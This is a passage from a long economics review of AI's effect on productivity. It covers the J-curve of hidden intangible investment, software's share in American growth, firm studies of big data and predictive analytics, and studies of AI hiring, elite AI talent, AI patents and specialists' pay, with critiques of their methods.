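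These figures depend heavily on the assumed value of λ/z. If it were 2, each dollar of software would come with $1 of hidden investment instead of $9, and by the equation the 18.2% would shrink to about 2%. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. The draft put true TFP 22% above the official level at the end of 2017, counting R&D, software and hardware, while the published article put it 15.9% above, counting software and hardware.

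The draft also gives a reason not to attribute every disappointing result to the J-curve. Recorded TFP growth in the United States fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, and the corrected rate fell by more, from 2.53% to 0.85%. Firms were making hidden investments before the slowdown too, so counting them doesn't eliminate it, at least if λ/z was the same in both periods.

AI investment was still small in those years. American GDP growth had slowed by about 0.55 percentage points since before the 2008 financial crisis, a shortfall of $107 billion in 2017. Measured corporate investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016. Each of those dollars would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment alongside it to account for the missing output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson thought this plausible for 2017 but unlikely for most earlier years, when firms spent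 much less on AI.

### What would count against the theory

The theory that AI's returns arrive late can be tested only if it limits how long the delay can be and how large the eventual gain must be. Otherwise, anyone could defend a disappointing AI project by saying that the gains are still to come, especially if the delay can last 40 years, as it did with electrification.

In the model, hidden investment lowers recorded TFP growth only while that investment grows faster than the capital stock. If AI spending has levelled off for several years and recorded growth is still poor, hidden investment can't explain it. The later gain should also be in proportion to the earlier loss. A firm that gave up 15 should eventually produce about 2.25 more a year, and if it produces only 0.3 more, it wasted most of the money. Hidden investment should also leave evidence, such as training hours, consultants'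 bills and changed job descriptions. A firm that bought licences and changed nothing else has no hidden capital to benefit from later.

Share prices are a weaker check, because λ is derived from them. Investors' enthusiasm for a technology raises λ, which raises the estimate of hidden investment used to explain low productivity. If part of the enthusiasm is a bubble, or part of the market value comes from monopoly profit, the equation counts assets that don't exist. Comparing λ with what firms actually spent on training and redesign would help to catch this.

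It might count against the theory if firms spent heavily on retraining and redesign for AI, stopped expanding that spending, and after seven years had neither higher output nor higher profits than similar firms that never started. The computer studies found large returns after roughly seven years. A researcher would have to keep counting firms that closed. Otherwise, the weakest firms would drop out of the data and the survivors' average would rise, which would look like the later rise in a J-curve.

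Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that American private nonfarm productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to the blog post *the coming productivity growth* (2021). Losing would count somewhat against his optimism about AI, but winning would be only weak evidence for the J-curve, since productivity can speed up for many reasons.

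### Software and American growth since 2017

Output per hour in American nonfarm business grew 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2017 and 2.0% a year between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues used growth accounting to measure how much of this came from software. Growth accounting splits growth in output per hour into capital deepening and TFP, as Baslandze and colleagues did with executives' answers. Bontadini and colleagues also counted intangible assets, such as software and research, as capital.

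They divide the economy into an upstream part that creates commercial knowledge and a downstream part that uses it. Software contributes through both. The production effect is TFP growth in making software, multiplied by the size of the software sector. The use effect is the growth in software per hour worked, multiplied by software's share of income. For example, if software earned 4% of all income and software per hour worked grew 10% a year, the use effect would be 0.4 percentage points.

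Together the two effects, including research on software, accounted for half of the 2.0% growth rate and half of the 1.2-point acceleration. The version published in 2026 reports the same figures, and Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI is already visible in American productivity statistics.

That conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports, because the calculation covers all software, including payroll systems. The period starts in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but most of it had passed before ChatGPT appeared. The one percentage point is better read as an upper limit on what AI contributed through software. Growth accounting also estimates software's effect on output from its share of income, which assumes that software is worth what firms pay for it. Because the calculation uses official figures for software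 and research, it leaves out the retraining and redesign that are central to the J-curve.

Bontadini and colleagues give a good reason to expect a shorter delay than with steam. Producing and delivering software already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam-engine production reached only in the 1860s, about a century after it began. Knowledge production as a whole, including design and marketing, accounts for 10% to 15%. The AI industry therefore doesn't have to grow from nothing, though firms still need time to reorganise.

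For the long run, they project that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. The boost depends on how much faster TFP grows upstream than downstream:

boost = (upstream share of output + intangibles' share of income ÷ labour's share of income) × upstream advantage in TFP growth

With an upstream share of 12%, income shares of 15% for intangibles and 60% for labour, and an advantage of 2 points, the boost would be (0.12 + 0.15/0.60) × 2, or 0.74 points. Halving the advantage halves the boost, and nobody yet knows what AI's advantage will be. Studies that instead add up savings on individual tasks have produced estimates from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year over the next decade. In one calculation, AI affects 30% of tasks, firms profitably automate 20% of those, and automation cuts the cost of each by 30%. The gain is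 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 points a year.

The long-run formula does not predict when the gains will arrive. The price of AI services gives one clue. Jonathan Haskel, who co-wrote the projection, reports that this price is falling by about 30% after adjusting for quality, and compares the decline with the fall in hardware prices in the 1990s and 2000s (Haskel 2026). Cheaper services encourage firms to buy more of them and to do more of the accompanying retraining and redesign. As long as that hidden investment grows faster than the stock firms have already built, the J-curve equation implies that recorded TFP growth will understate actual growth, and the rise will show up only after the spending boom slows.

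## Productivity studies of big data and analytics

The hidden investments behind the J-curve are nearly impossible to observe in a whole economy, but researchers can look for them in individual firms. If a data system benefits a firm only once it has the right people and working habits, firms that already have them should benefit sooner. Earlier studies of computers and other IT had found that returns depended on workers' skills and on how firms organised their work. Economists then looked for the same pattern in big data analytics, which spread through American business before deep learning did.

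### Hadoop and the people who could run it

Hadoop is a good test case for technical talent because the software is free and runs on cheap, ordinary computers. Most of what a firm spends on it goes to the people who install and maintain it. The retailer Sears used Hadoop to analyze its marketing to loyalty-club members in one week instead of six, but at first it struggled to find people who knew the system.

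In *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (2014), Prasanna Tambe measured firms' investment in Hadoop by the number of employees who listed Hadoop skills on LinkedIn. Profiles also show where people work, so he could measure these skills by region. Silicon Valley had 4% of American IT jobs but more than 30% of the workers with Hadoop skills. Skills in older technologies were spread much more evenly.

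Tambe expected Hadoop to pay best where other firms were investing in it too. In simplified form, the test adds three terms to the production function:

log Y = a + α log K + β log L + γH + δM + θ(H × M)

H is the firm's own investment in Hadoop skills, and M is the investment of other firms that hire from the same pool of workers. The return on the firm's own investment is γ + θM, so it rises with M if θ is positive. If γ is zero and θ is 0.03, for example, raising H by one unit adds nothing to output in a city with no other Hadoop users (M = 0) and about 3% in a city with many (M = 1). The coefficient δ shows whether firms that don't use Hadoop gain from being near firms that do.

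Tambe found that Hadoop investment from 2006 to 2011 was associated with 3% faster productivity growth, but only in firms that had large data assets and were in labour markets where other firms were also investing. He found no measurable return for other firms. His summary for MIT instead describes the 3% as an output elasticity, which concerns the level of output rather than its growth. Under that interpretation, a firm that doubled its Hadoop investment would produce about 2% more. Both versions include the same condition on location.

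Location matters because workers take their know-how to new employers. In the late 2000s few universities taught Hadoop, so most people learned it at work, and employers that wanted experienced staff had to hire from other early adopters. *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* used online résumés to track IT workers' moves between firms. Over two decades, IT investments by the firms a company hired these workers from contributed 20% to 30% as much to its productivity growth as its own IT investments did. These moves also explained most of the benefit of being near other IT-intensive firms, while moves by workers in other occupations had no such effect.

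By the same reasoning, the local advantage should fade as the skills spread. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has been around since the 1970s, and universities everywhere teach it. Tambe found that returns on SQL databases did not depend on what neighbouring firms were doing. In *Why It Pays to Be Where the IT Talent Already Is* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he concludes that a firm far from the talent may do better to keep its traditional database or wait until the skills are easier to find.

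Firms near the talent have to compete for it, and higher wages could absorb the gain. Tambe, Ye and Cappelli (2019), in *Paying to Program*, tested whether IT workers accept lower pay to work with new systems. They found that much of the attraction was the skills workers pick up on the job, mainly for younger workers at employers that encourage learning. The effect was stronger in larger labour markets, so an early adopter there may keep some of the gain that would otherwise go to wages.

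Two of Tambe's comparisons count against a Silicon Valley boom as the explanation. Firms there that didn't use Hadoop gained nothing from being near firms that did, and SQL showed no local advantage. Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A web company that doubles its customers also has twice as much data to store, so it may adopt Hadoop because it is growing. Such companies tend to have a lot of data and to cluster near other Hadoop users, so they could account for both of Tambe's conditions even if Hadoop did nothing for productivity.

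### Managers who decide by data

In *Strength in Numbers*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim (2011) measured how firms used data rather than whether they owned data tools, which managers may ignore. In 2008 they and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed large American listed companies. Human resources managers rated, on five-point scales, how far the company relied on data when creating products, whether it depended on data for decisions in general, and whether it had the data it needed. The researchers combined the answers into one index and related it to the sales of 179 firms between 2005 and 2009, controlling for materials, capital, IT staff, other staff, wages and industry.

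Firms one standard deviation above average on the index were 4.6% more productive. Judging by the spread of the answers, one standard deviation is only about 0.7 of a point on each question, so a small difference in one manager's ratings goes with a large difference in productivity. The ratings may partly reflect success, since a manager at a thriving company may be more willing to say that it has the data it needs.

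To deal with reverse causation, the researchers used three instruments: how easily a firm could change its organisation, how old it was, and how consistent its practices were across the company. The estimate rose to 5.9%, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 12%. Because the two estimates did not differ significantly, the researchers concluded that the original was unbiased, but with an interval that wide, the test would have missed a large bias. The instruments are also questionable. A company with consistent practices probably has good managers, who would raise productivity with or without data. The three instruments gave similar answers, but they would also do so if all three reflected good management.

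The survey took place only once, so the researchers could not compare a firm before and after it changed its habits. They did split the years for the 72 firms with complete records, and found that the 2008 answers were associated with 5.4% higher productivity in 2005–2007 and 5.2% in 2008–2009. They took the similar estimates as reassurance that the index describes a firm's habits throughout the period. But the estimates would probably also be similar if the index measured a lasting advantage that has little to do with data, such as good management.

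Their evidence on complementary assets comes from share prices. Each dollar of IT capital was associated with about $13 of market value, and with about $6.50 more at firms one standard deviation higher on the index. Buildings and machinery had no significant premium of this kind.

The share of American manufacturing plants that based decisions on data rose from 11% in 2005 to 30% in 2010, according to *The Uneven Rise of Data Driven Decision Making*, a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The practice was most common in large plants with a lot of IT and educated workers. Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2017) found that it went with productivity gains of 3% or more, which appeared only after a plant adopted it. Because their study followed plants over time, it is better evidence than a single survey. The effect is somewhat smaller than the 2011 estimate, though the two measures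 are not the same. The differences in performance also shrank over time, which Brynjolfsson and McElheran attribute to firms learning and building up complementary practices.

### Forecasting in 30,000 factories

The largest of these studies is about predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast things like demand, output or staffing. For *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) worked with the US Census Bureau to add a question to a mandatory survey of factories. Respondents at more than 30,000 plants reported how often their plant relied on such forecasts in 2015 and, from memory, in 2010. About 73% used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% in 2015, though most users relied on it only yearly or monthly.

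Plants that used analytics sold 2.9% more than similar plants with the same labour, capital and materials. The gap fell to 1.45%, or about $464,000 a year for an average plant with $32 million of sales, when the researchers also controlled for IT capital, workers' education, production design and management practices. These other differences therefore accounted for about half of the original gap, and differences the survey didn't measure may explain some of the rest.

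The researchers tried to rule this out in two ways. First, they used government rules as an instrument. About a quarter of the plants reported that regulators influenced what data they collected, often for environmental or safety reasons. These plants already have the sensors and record-keeping that forecasting needs, and they used predictive analytics more. With this instrument, each step up in how often plants used predictive analytics, such as from yearly to monthly, raised sales by 5.1%, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary regression.

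That difference is suspiciously large. Going from never to daily use, a change of four steps, would raise sales by more than 20% with no extra inputs. The researchers suggest that random error in the survey answers shrank the ordinary estimate. By the attenuation formula, error alone would explain the difference only if noise made up more than four-fifths of the variation in measured use among otherwise similar plants. They also suggest that the plants that responded to regulation had the most to gain.

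A third possibility is that mandated data help a plant directly, as the researchers' own example suggests. When Paul O'Neill took over the aluminium company Alcoa and made safety the priority, the company began to collect data on accidents and, with them, on equipment maintenance. Productivity rose along with safety. A plant that uses such data to find worn-out machines gains without forecasting anything, but the instrumental-variable estimate would include that gain in the effect of predictive analytics.

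The second attempt, a test of timing, is more convincing. The researchers followed plants each year from 2010 to 2016. Plants that adopted predictive analytics between 2010 and 2015 performed no differently from non-adopters up to 2013, pulled ahead in 2014 and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016. If already successful plants were the ones that adopted, these later adopters should have been ahead from the start. The test can't rule out other causes, such as a new plant manager who arrived in 2013 and introduced forecasting along with other improvements.

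The average also hides large differences between plants:

| Plant characteristic | Gain from predictive analytics with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| IT capital in the top 10% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of staff with degrees in the top 25% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production designed for steady flow | 3.1% | 0.1% |

None of the gains in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Steady-flow plants make large volumes of a few products on a continuous line. Their machines carry more sensors, and conditions change little from day to day, so past data are a good guide. A job shop that makes a different part for each customer has less data, and what it learns from one order may not apply to the next.

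Production design is the most informative of the three characteristics because it is the least likely to be a result of success. A plant that does well can buy more computers and hire more graduates, but it rarely rebuilds its production line. Fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to continuous flow. The difference between the two groups was also clearest for production design, while the difference of 3.3 percentage points for IT capital was significant only at the 10% level.

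### Industry, size and the kind of work

Outside manufacturing, researchers have had to use smaller samples. *The Effect of Big Data and Analytics on Firm Performance* (Müller, Fay and vom Brocke, 2018) used records of the analytics systems that 814 companies owned between 2008 and 2014. Systems in live use were associated with 3% to 7% higher productivity in industries that use a lot of IT or are highly competitive, but the study detected no improvement in other industries. It counts from the date a system goes live, which probably leaves out part of the installation period, when the J-curve predicts a loss, so a firm deciding whether to buy can expect less than these figures at first. The companies also chose when to adopt, and *The Power of Prediction* cites this study as an example of how such self-selection makes it hard to establish cause.

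Competition also seems to matter for the link between analytics and profitability. Raguseo, Vitari and Pigni (2020), in *Profiting from big data analytics*, followed 176 firms from 2004 to 2016 and found that the link was weaker in industries that a few firms dominate. It was stronger in larger firms.

Conti, Godinho de Matos and Valentini (2024), in *Big Data Analytics, Firm Size, and Performance*, found that small firms also gain from analytics, but mainly in sales, while large firms gain mainly in value added. They infer that large firms tend to use analytics to cut costs, and small ones to sell new products. For example, a manufacturer with $100 million of sales and $60 million of purchased materials might use its data to cut materials waste by $2 million. Its value added would rise 5%, from $40 million to $42 million, while its sales stayed the same. The same percentage saving is worth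 more to a large firm because it applies to more output, while the analysts cost about the same. Large firms' gains in value added also fit the finding that they profit more, since value added is closer to profit than sales are.

Analytics also suits some tasks better than others. Wu and Hitt's *How Do Data Skills Affect Firm Productivity* used résumés to count employees with data skills at 330 large firms between 1987 and 2007, and a 2008 survey to measure the firms' practices. Data skills and an emphasis on improving processes raised productivity together, but neither did so alone. Data skills did not help firms that emphasised innovation, and in some estimates that combination lowered productivity. General IT skills did not show this pattern.

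Wu and Hitt's explanation is that a firm's operations produce plenty of data about existing processes, while nobody has data on how customers will use a product that doesn't exist yet. They cite the first iPad, which Steve Jobs developed without market research. In *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, the later version of this work, Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020) added the patents of more than 2,000 listed firms and qualified the result. Analytics was also valuable to firms that invent by combining a wide range of existing technologies, since software can search through far more of them than an engineer can. It still seemed less useful for entirely new technologies. In *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation*, Wu, Lou and Hitt (2019) concluded that analytics helps most when a firm's inventors work in separate groups rather than a single central group.

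The earlier paper's design has two weaknesses. First, a 2008 survey is a poor guide to how a firm worked in 1987, so the study must have misclassified some firms. Second, Wu and Hitt used the data skills at the companies each firm exchanged employees with as an instrument, assuming that those skills affect the firm only by making data talent cheaper to hire. *Job Hopping* gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because recruits from IT-intensive firms bring other useful know-how that would raise productivity even if they never analysed any data.

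### Comparing the estimates

| Study | Sample and years | Measure of data use | Estimated gain | Where the gain appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* | Firms with staff on LinkedIn, 2006–2011 | Employees with Hadoop skills | 3% faster productivity growth | Data-rich firms near other Hadoop investors |
| *Strength in Numbers* | 179 large US listed firms, 2005–2009 | Managers' ratings of reliance on data | 4.6% per standard deviation | Average across the sample |
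| Müller and colleagues | 814 companies, 2008–2014 | Analytics systems in live use | 3–7% | IT-intensive or competitive industries |
| Wu and colleagues | 331 surveyed firms; patents of over 2,000 listed firms | Data analytics capabilities | No single figure | Firms that improve processes or recombine technologies |
| *The Power of Prediction* | Over 30,000 US factories, 2010 and 2015 | Any use of forecasting models | 1.45–2.9% | Plants with high IT capital, educated staff or steady flow |
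| Conti and colleagues | Large and small firms, published 2024 | Use of big data analytics | No single figure | Value added in large firms, sales in small ones |

Most of the percentages are close together, but they measure different things. The 4.6% comes from comparing a firm that relies heavily on data with an average one, and the 1.45% from comparing factories that forecast at least once a year with those that never do. The percentage also depends on how output is measured. In *The Power of Prediction*, the gain was 1.45% in sales but 2.2% in value added, which is a smaller total, so the same dollar gain is a larger share of it.

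More usefully, the studies agree that firms with complementary assets gained much more than firms without them. Those assets were nearby specialists in one study, IT capital in another and a suitable kind of work in a third. Some caution is needed, because a researcher who tests enough characteristics will eventually find one that seems to matter by chance, and "no measurable return" can mean that the group was too small or too varied to show a modest one. But several teams using different data found the same general pattern, which theory had predicted.

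The pattern also makes simple reverse causation less likely. If successful firms just had more money to spend on analytics, users should look more productive in every kind of firm, including job shops as well as steady-flow plants. The evidence fits better with firms adopting analytics when they expect it to suit them. In that case the gains are real for the firms that adopted, but a firm without the same advantages shouldn't expect the same result from copying them.

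The timing tests in factories are the strongest evidence of a causal effect, and they support a productivity gain of a few per cent. The 2011 survey is the weakest because it does little to rule out good management as the real cause. The other studies fall between the two.

Nearly all of the evidence with known dates ends by 2016. Hadoop was new and scarce in Tambe's data, but four out of five American factories already used some form of predictive analytics in 2015, so using it no longer distinguishes a firm from others. Few factories used machine learning even in 2018, and the forecasts in these studies came mostly from simpler statistical models.

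## Productivity and growth studies of AI hiring

Babina and colleagues tested whether firms that hired more AI workers grew faster. They used their résumé counts to relate the rise in each firm's share of AI workers between 2010 and 2018 to its growth over the same period, for 1,052 listed American firms. They excluded the information and professional services industries to study firms that use AI rather than firms that invent it.

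### Growth without productivity

In simplified form, the regression is:

change in log sales, 2010–2018 = β × rise in AI share + controls

The rise in AI share is in standard deviations, so β is the extra growth that goes with one more standard deviation of AI hiring. The controls cover the firm's industry, and its size, age, cash and local labour market in 2010. Using changes compares each firm with itself, as firm fixed effects do. The researchers then repeated it with other outcomes:

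| Outcome | Change with one standard deviation more AI hiring | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +19.5% | 6% to 33% |
| Employment | +18.1% | 1% to 35% |
| Market value | +22.3% | 5% to 39% |
| Operating expenses | +19.1% | 6% to 32% |
| Sales per worker | +1.3% | −3% to 6% |
| TFP | −0.3% | −8% to 7% |
| Trademarks | +13.4% | −2% to 29% |
| Product patents | +23.9% | 18% to 30% |
| Process patents | +1.4% | −9% to 12% |

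Sales grew about 2% a year faster, but the number of employees grew almost as fast, so sales per worker barely changed. These firms resemble the one in the opening example that adds a half-size copy of itself.

The evidence for growth is stronger than the evidence that productivity stayed the same. The range for TFP runs from an 8% fall to a 7% rise, so the test could easily have missed a gain of the size found in most studies of big data analytics, which was 1% to 7%. Sales per worker is a tighter test and makes a gain much above 6% unlikely. Both measures use revenue, so they would also miss a gain that firms passed on to customers through lower prices. Babina and colleagues looked for this and found no change in the firms' markups.

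The growth was concentrated in larger firms. One standard deviation more AI hiring was associated with 20.4% more sales in the largest third of firms and 18.3% more in the middle third, but with no difference in the smallest third. Babina and colleagues suggest that large firms benefit more because their ordinary business produces more data.

Industries that hired more AI workers also grew faster as a whole, so the growth doesn't seem to have come only at the expense of rivals in the same industry. The industry gains were smaller in data that include private firms. Sales in those industries also became more concentrated in the biggest companies.

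In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI between 2010 and 2023. In their model, firms need fewer workers of a given kind as the average exposure of those workers' tasks rises. A firm could therefore increase its total employment by a fifth and still employ fewer people in its most exposed jobs.

### Whether the hiring came first

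Growing firms hire more people of every kind, so a rise in AI hiring may be a result of growth rather than its cause. Babina and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the share of a firm's workers who work in AI, which stays the same if the firm doubles every department. They also followed firms each year from two years before a rise in AI hiring to five years after. Firms that were about to hire more AI workers had grown no faster than others. Their sales pulled ahead two to three years after the hiring, by 1.5% to 2% for each standard deviation of one year's AI hiring, and the difference lasted through the fifth year.

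The delay is consistent with AI workers causing the growth, but also with firms hiring them as part of an expansion they had already planned. A retailer that decides in 2012 to sell online might hire data scientists in 2013 and open new warehouses in 2015. Its sales would then rise two years after the AI hiring even if the data scientists contributed nothing.

To deal with this, Babina and colleagues used an instrument based on where each firm's employees had studied. They calculated the share of its science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities that were strong in AI research between 2005 and 2009, such as Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They identified these universities mostly by counting AI researchers.

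Firms tend to keep recruiting from the same universities. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of new graduates taking AI jobs tripled to about 1.5% at the strong universities but stayed below 0.5% elsewhere. Firms with high scores could therefore hire AI workers more easily, through ties formed before most businesses took an interest in AI.

With this instrument and the full set of controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring raised sales by 32%, employment by 33% and market value by 36%. These estimates are imprecise (the range for sales is 2% to 61%) and don't differ statistically from those made without the instrument. The estimates with the instrument also showed no effect on productivity.

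The instrument's main weakness is that universities with strong AI research may help firms in other ways. Babina and colleagues controlled for firms' ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also showed that firms that scored high on the instrument had not grown faster between 2000 and 2008. That comparison would miss the effect of skills that became valuable only after 2010, such as building mobile apps, if the same universities taught them well.

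Location is another weakness of the instrument. Firms hire 38% of their new graduates from universities in their home state, so a high score partly identifies firms in places like California that boomed in the 2010s. Controlling for the state reduced the effect on sales from 47% to 32% and the effect on employment from 58% to 33%. Differences within a state, such as between Silicon Valley and the rest of California, could explain some of the remaining effect, although the regression also controls for local wages and education. The instrument makes it more likely that AI hiring caused growth, but it gives little indication of how much.

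### New products

Babina and colleagues argue that AI made it cheaper to develop products. Moderna used algorithms in developing the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. The construction equipment maker Caterpillar built AI into its machinery to make it safer and more flexible. A new product brings in sales but also needs its own staff, equipment and marketing, so a firm can grow this way without becoming more productive.

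The patent results support this explanation. Firms that hired more AI workers obtained more product patents but no more process patents, which cover ways of making things more cheaply. The résumé method counts people with AI patents as AI workers, which alone could link AI hiring to patents. However, the researchers found similar results with job advertisements, which don't involve patents. Trademarks and firms' descriptions of their products in annual reports provide weaker evidence. Those descriptions changed more at firms that hired AI workers, but the difference was no longer significant with the full controls.

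The J-curve could also explain the missing productivity gain. To test this, Babina and colleagues related AI hiring between 2010 and 2014 to productivity through 2018, and again found no gain. This is only weak evidence against the J-curve, because AI hiring was still rare before 2014 and the returns to computers took five to seven years to build up.

### Students of the leading AI scientists

A few exceptional AI workers may matter more than the average one. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people trained by the field's most cited researchers. The team divided AI into ten subfields and picked the top 0.2% of authors in each by citation record, about 2,000 scientists. They then used dissertation records, CVs and LinkedIn to trace these scientists' doctoral students and postdocs, about 22,000 of whom were in the United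 States.

The results for firms must be based on far fewer than 22,000 people, because the researchers had job records for only a little over 5,000 people in 2024, and many of those worked at universities. The researchers were also still collecting data for some subfields.

They matched these graduates to listed companies and estimated a production function:

log Y = α log K + β log L + δ log T + ρ log R + firm, year and industry effects

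Here Y is value added, R is spending on research and development, and T is the number of these graduates the firm has hired so far. With all the controls, δ was 0.10 across all firms, 0.13 in manufacturing and 0.09 in information. The estimate for information fell to 0.062 when the researchers used T from two years earlier. These estimates show larger gains in manufacturing than in information, although the researchers describe the information industry as having the larger gains.

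Baviskar and colleagues conclude that doubling the number of such graduates raises value added by 6.2% to 13%. These figures treat the elasticity, δ, as the percentage gain from doubling, an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The exact formula, 2^δ − 1, gives a gain of about 4% to 9%. Their estimates for labour productivity, 0.053 to 0.124, also imply a gain of about 4% to 9%.

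Even the corrected figures are hard to believe as effects of the hiring alone. Zero has no logarithm, so a regression like this must somehow include firms with no such graduates. If the researchers added one to each count, as they did for research spending, the first hire has the same effect as a doubling. With δ at 0.10, a firm with $1 billion of value added would gain about $70 million a year from one person. More plausibly, firms often make their first such hire when they are already starting a larger AI programme.

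Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge that firms may recruit these graduates because they expect to become more productive. They report that future hiring doesn't predict current productivity, which counts against the simplest form of reverse causation. But a new strategy could still lead a firm to hire the graduates and make other improvements at the same time. Their measure also includes graduates who have left the firm, so it can never fall, and it rises most at firms that can keep recruiting for decades.

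The definition of value added is also a problem. In the main text it is sales minus the cost of goods sold, and the appendix also subtracts administrative costs. Both versions subtract a large part of the wage bill, which economists normally include in value added. The appendix version is close to operating profit, and a regression in logarithms would have to leave out any firm that made a loss on that measure.

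### Firms that patent AI

The paper's best evidence of a causal effect is an event study of AI patents, not hiring. Baviskar and colleagues matched each firm that filed its first AI patent with a similar firm that had none. The two groups' productivity followed the same path for five years before the patent. Five years after it, the patenting firms had 25% to 30% more value added than their matches, with capital, labour and research spending held constant.

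Firms usually file a patent after their research has produced something, so a firm that hired the same graduates but invented nothing would not count as a patenting firm in this comparison. The researchers connect the two findings by showing that firms with twice as many graduates had roughly 40% to 90% more AI patents, depending on how they counted. This is only a correlation, and firms may hire these graduates because they already plan to invent.

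An earlier project, *Quantifying the impact of AI on productivity and labor demand*, by Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues, used Census Bureau records on individual firms and also found gains among those that patent AI. According to Baviskar and colleagues, the 2024 version found that labour productivity grew significantly faster after firms obtained AI patents, and an event study supported a causal interpretation. The two projects are not independent, because Lee Branstetter and Eduard Hovy worked on both. Their results can also be consistent with those of Babina and colleagues, because firms that invent AI may gain an advantage that firms applying known methods don't.

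### Why the studies disagree about productivity

| | Babina and colleagues | Baviskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent | Anyone whose job, patents or publications involve AI | Students and postdocs of about 2,000 leading scientists |
| Firms | Listed, outside information and professional services | Listed, all industries |
| Years | Change from 2010 to 2018 | Year by year, with hires from 1990 to 2024 |
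| Measure | Share of staff | Number hired so far |
| Output | Sales | Sales minus recorded costs |
| Main controls | Industry, and the firm's size, age, cash and location in 2010 | Research spending, and firm, year and industry effects |
| Productivity | No detectable change | 4% to 9% higher with twice as many graduates |

The difference in industries explains little. Baviskar and colleagues found their largest gains in manufacturing, which the other study includes.

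The returns to hiring AI talent could depend heavily on the type of talent. Many AI workers in the 2010s applied methods that any competitor could learn, while someone trained by a leading researcher may know unpublished methods. Returns could also differ in later years, since AI improved greatly after 2018. Baviskar and colleagues estimate one figure for the whole period, so their results can't show whether the gains are recent.

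Differences in how the studies measure talent and output probably explain part of the gap. The number of graduates tends to rise as a firm expands, and expanding firms also build software and know-how that the capital figures leave out, so the coefficient on graduates includes the contribution of those assets. Measuring graduates as a share of staff is less prone to this problem. The output measure also matters, because the same dollar gain is a larger percentage of value added than of sales.

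Babina and colleagues did more to establish causation, while Baviskar and colleagues had far more observations and so a better chance of detecting a modest gain. Measuring elite graduates as a share of staff, at the same firms and over the same years as the earlier study, would show whether the results differ because of the people studied or the methods used.

### AI skills outside the technical department

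Both studies count AI workers without considering who else in the firm can use what they build. A hospital's AI team may produce an accurate diagnostic model, but radiologists who don't understand how it works may trust it too much or ignore it. In *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, Tambe (2025) tested whether AI is worth more to firms whose managers, lawyers, scientists and clinicians have AI skills. Employers already seemed to want these skills outside IT, as only a third of the American job advertisements that asked for AI or data science skills by 2016 were for IT jobs.

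Tambe measured a firm's investment by the AI and data science skills of its IT staff. He measured how widespread the skills were by the share of workers who had them among those whose jobs require specialist knowledge and many decisions. He related both measures to market value, using about 7,200 yearly observations of listed firms from 2015 to 2021. A firm with 10% more AI and data science skills in its IT staff was worth about 0.5% more. His table of estimates suggests that this premium was about 10% larger at firms where the skills were one standard deviation more widespread, though his text gives 15%.

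Several checks suggest that the result is specific to AI. In the last two years of the data, AI investment and widespread AI skills were associated with higher market value. Tambe found no such association for investment in databases or networks, or when the widespread skills were in cloud computing. The association was also weaker when the people with AI skills had jobs that involve few decisions.

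The result disappeared when Tambe compared each firm only with itself over time. He suggests that firms need more than seven years to build this mix of skills. It is also possible that valuable, well-run firms attract both kinds of worker, in which case training accountants to use AI wouldn't make another firm more valuable. The study measures what investors expect, so it can't show whether such firms produce more.

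### What is left after pay

A productive specialist is a good investment only if the specialist's pay leaves the firm some of the gain. Babina and colleagues report that prominent AI researchers earn millions of dollars, and offers have since gone much higher. In June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, and firms rarely publish these contracts, so the figure is at best a guide to the top of the market.

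Neither hiring study records what the specialists earned, so it is impossible to subtract pay from the gain directly. The production function does give a rough break-even point:

break-even pay per graduate = δ × value added ÷ number of graduates

With δ at 0.10, a firm with $1 billion of value added would break even paying 20 of these graduates $5 million a year each, or 200 of them $500,000 each. A $100 million bonus spread over four years costs $25 million a year before salary. A firm with $100 billion of value added could afford that for each of its elite graduates only if it had no more than 400 of them.

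These figures favor the firm because they treat the whole estimate as an effect of the graduates and leave out the cost of the computing that AI researchers need. But they describe the average graduate, and a firm that pays $100 million presumably expects far more than that. Competition between employers may also give researchers much of the gain.

The 2010–2018 study provides more direct evidence, at least for ordinary AI workers. Firms' operating expenses, which include most pay, rose by 19.1% while sales rose by 19.5%. At those rates, a firm with $1 billion of sales and $900 million of expenses would have increased its profit from $100 million to about $123 million. Its costs would have stayed at roughly the same share of sales, so it would have earned more because it was bigger.

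Part of the 22.3% rise in market value could be new money that lenders and shareholders put in to fund the growth, since the study's measure includes debt as well as shares. Babina and colleagues also found higher returns to shareholders at firms that hired more AI workers, even after adjusting for risk. New money doesn't raise those returns by itself, so investors at least expected the firms to keep part of the gain.

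## Market value compared across firms

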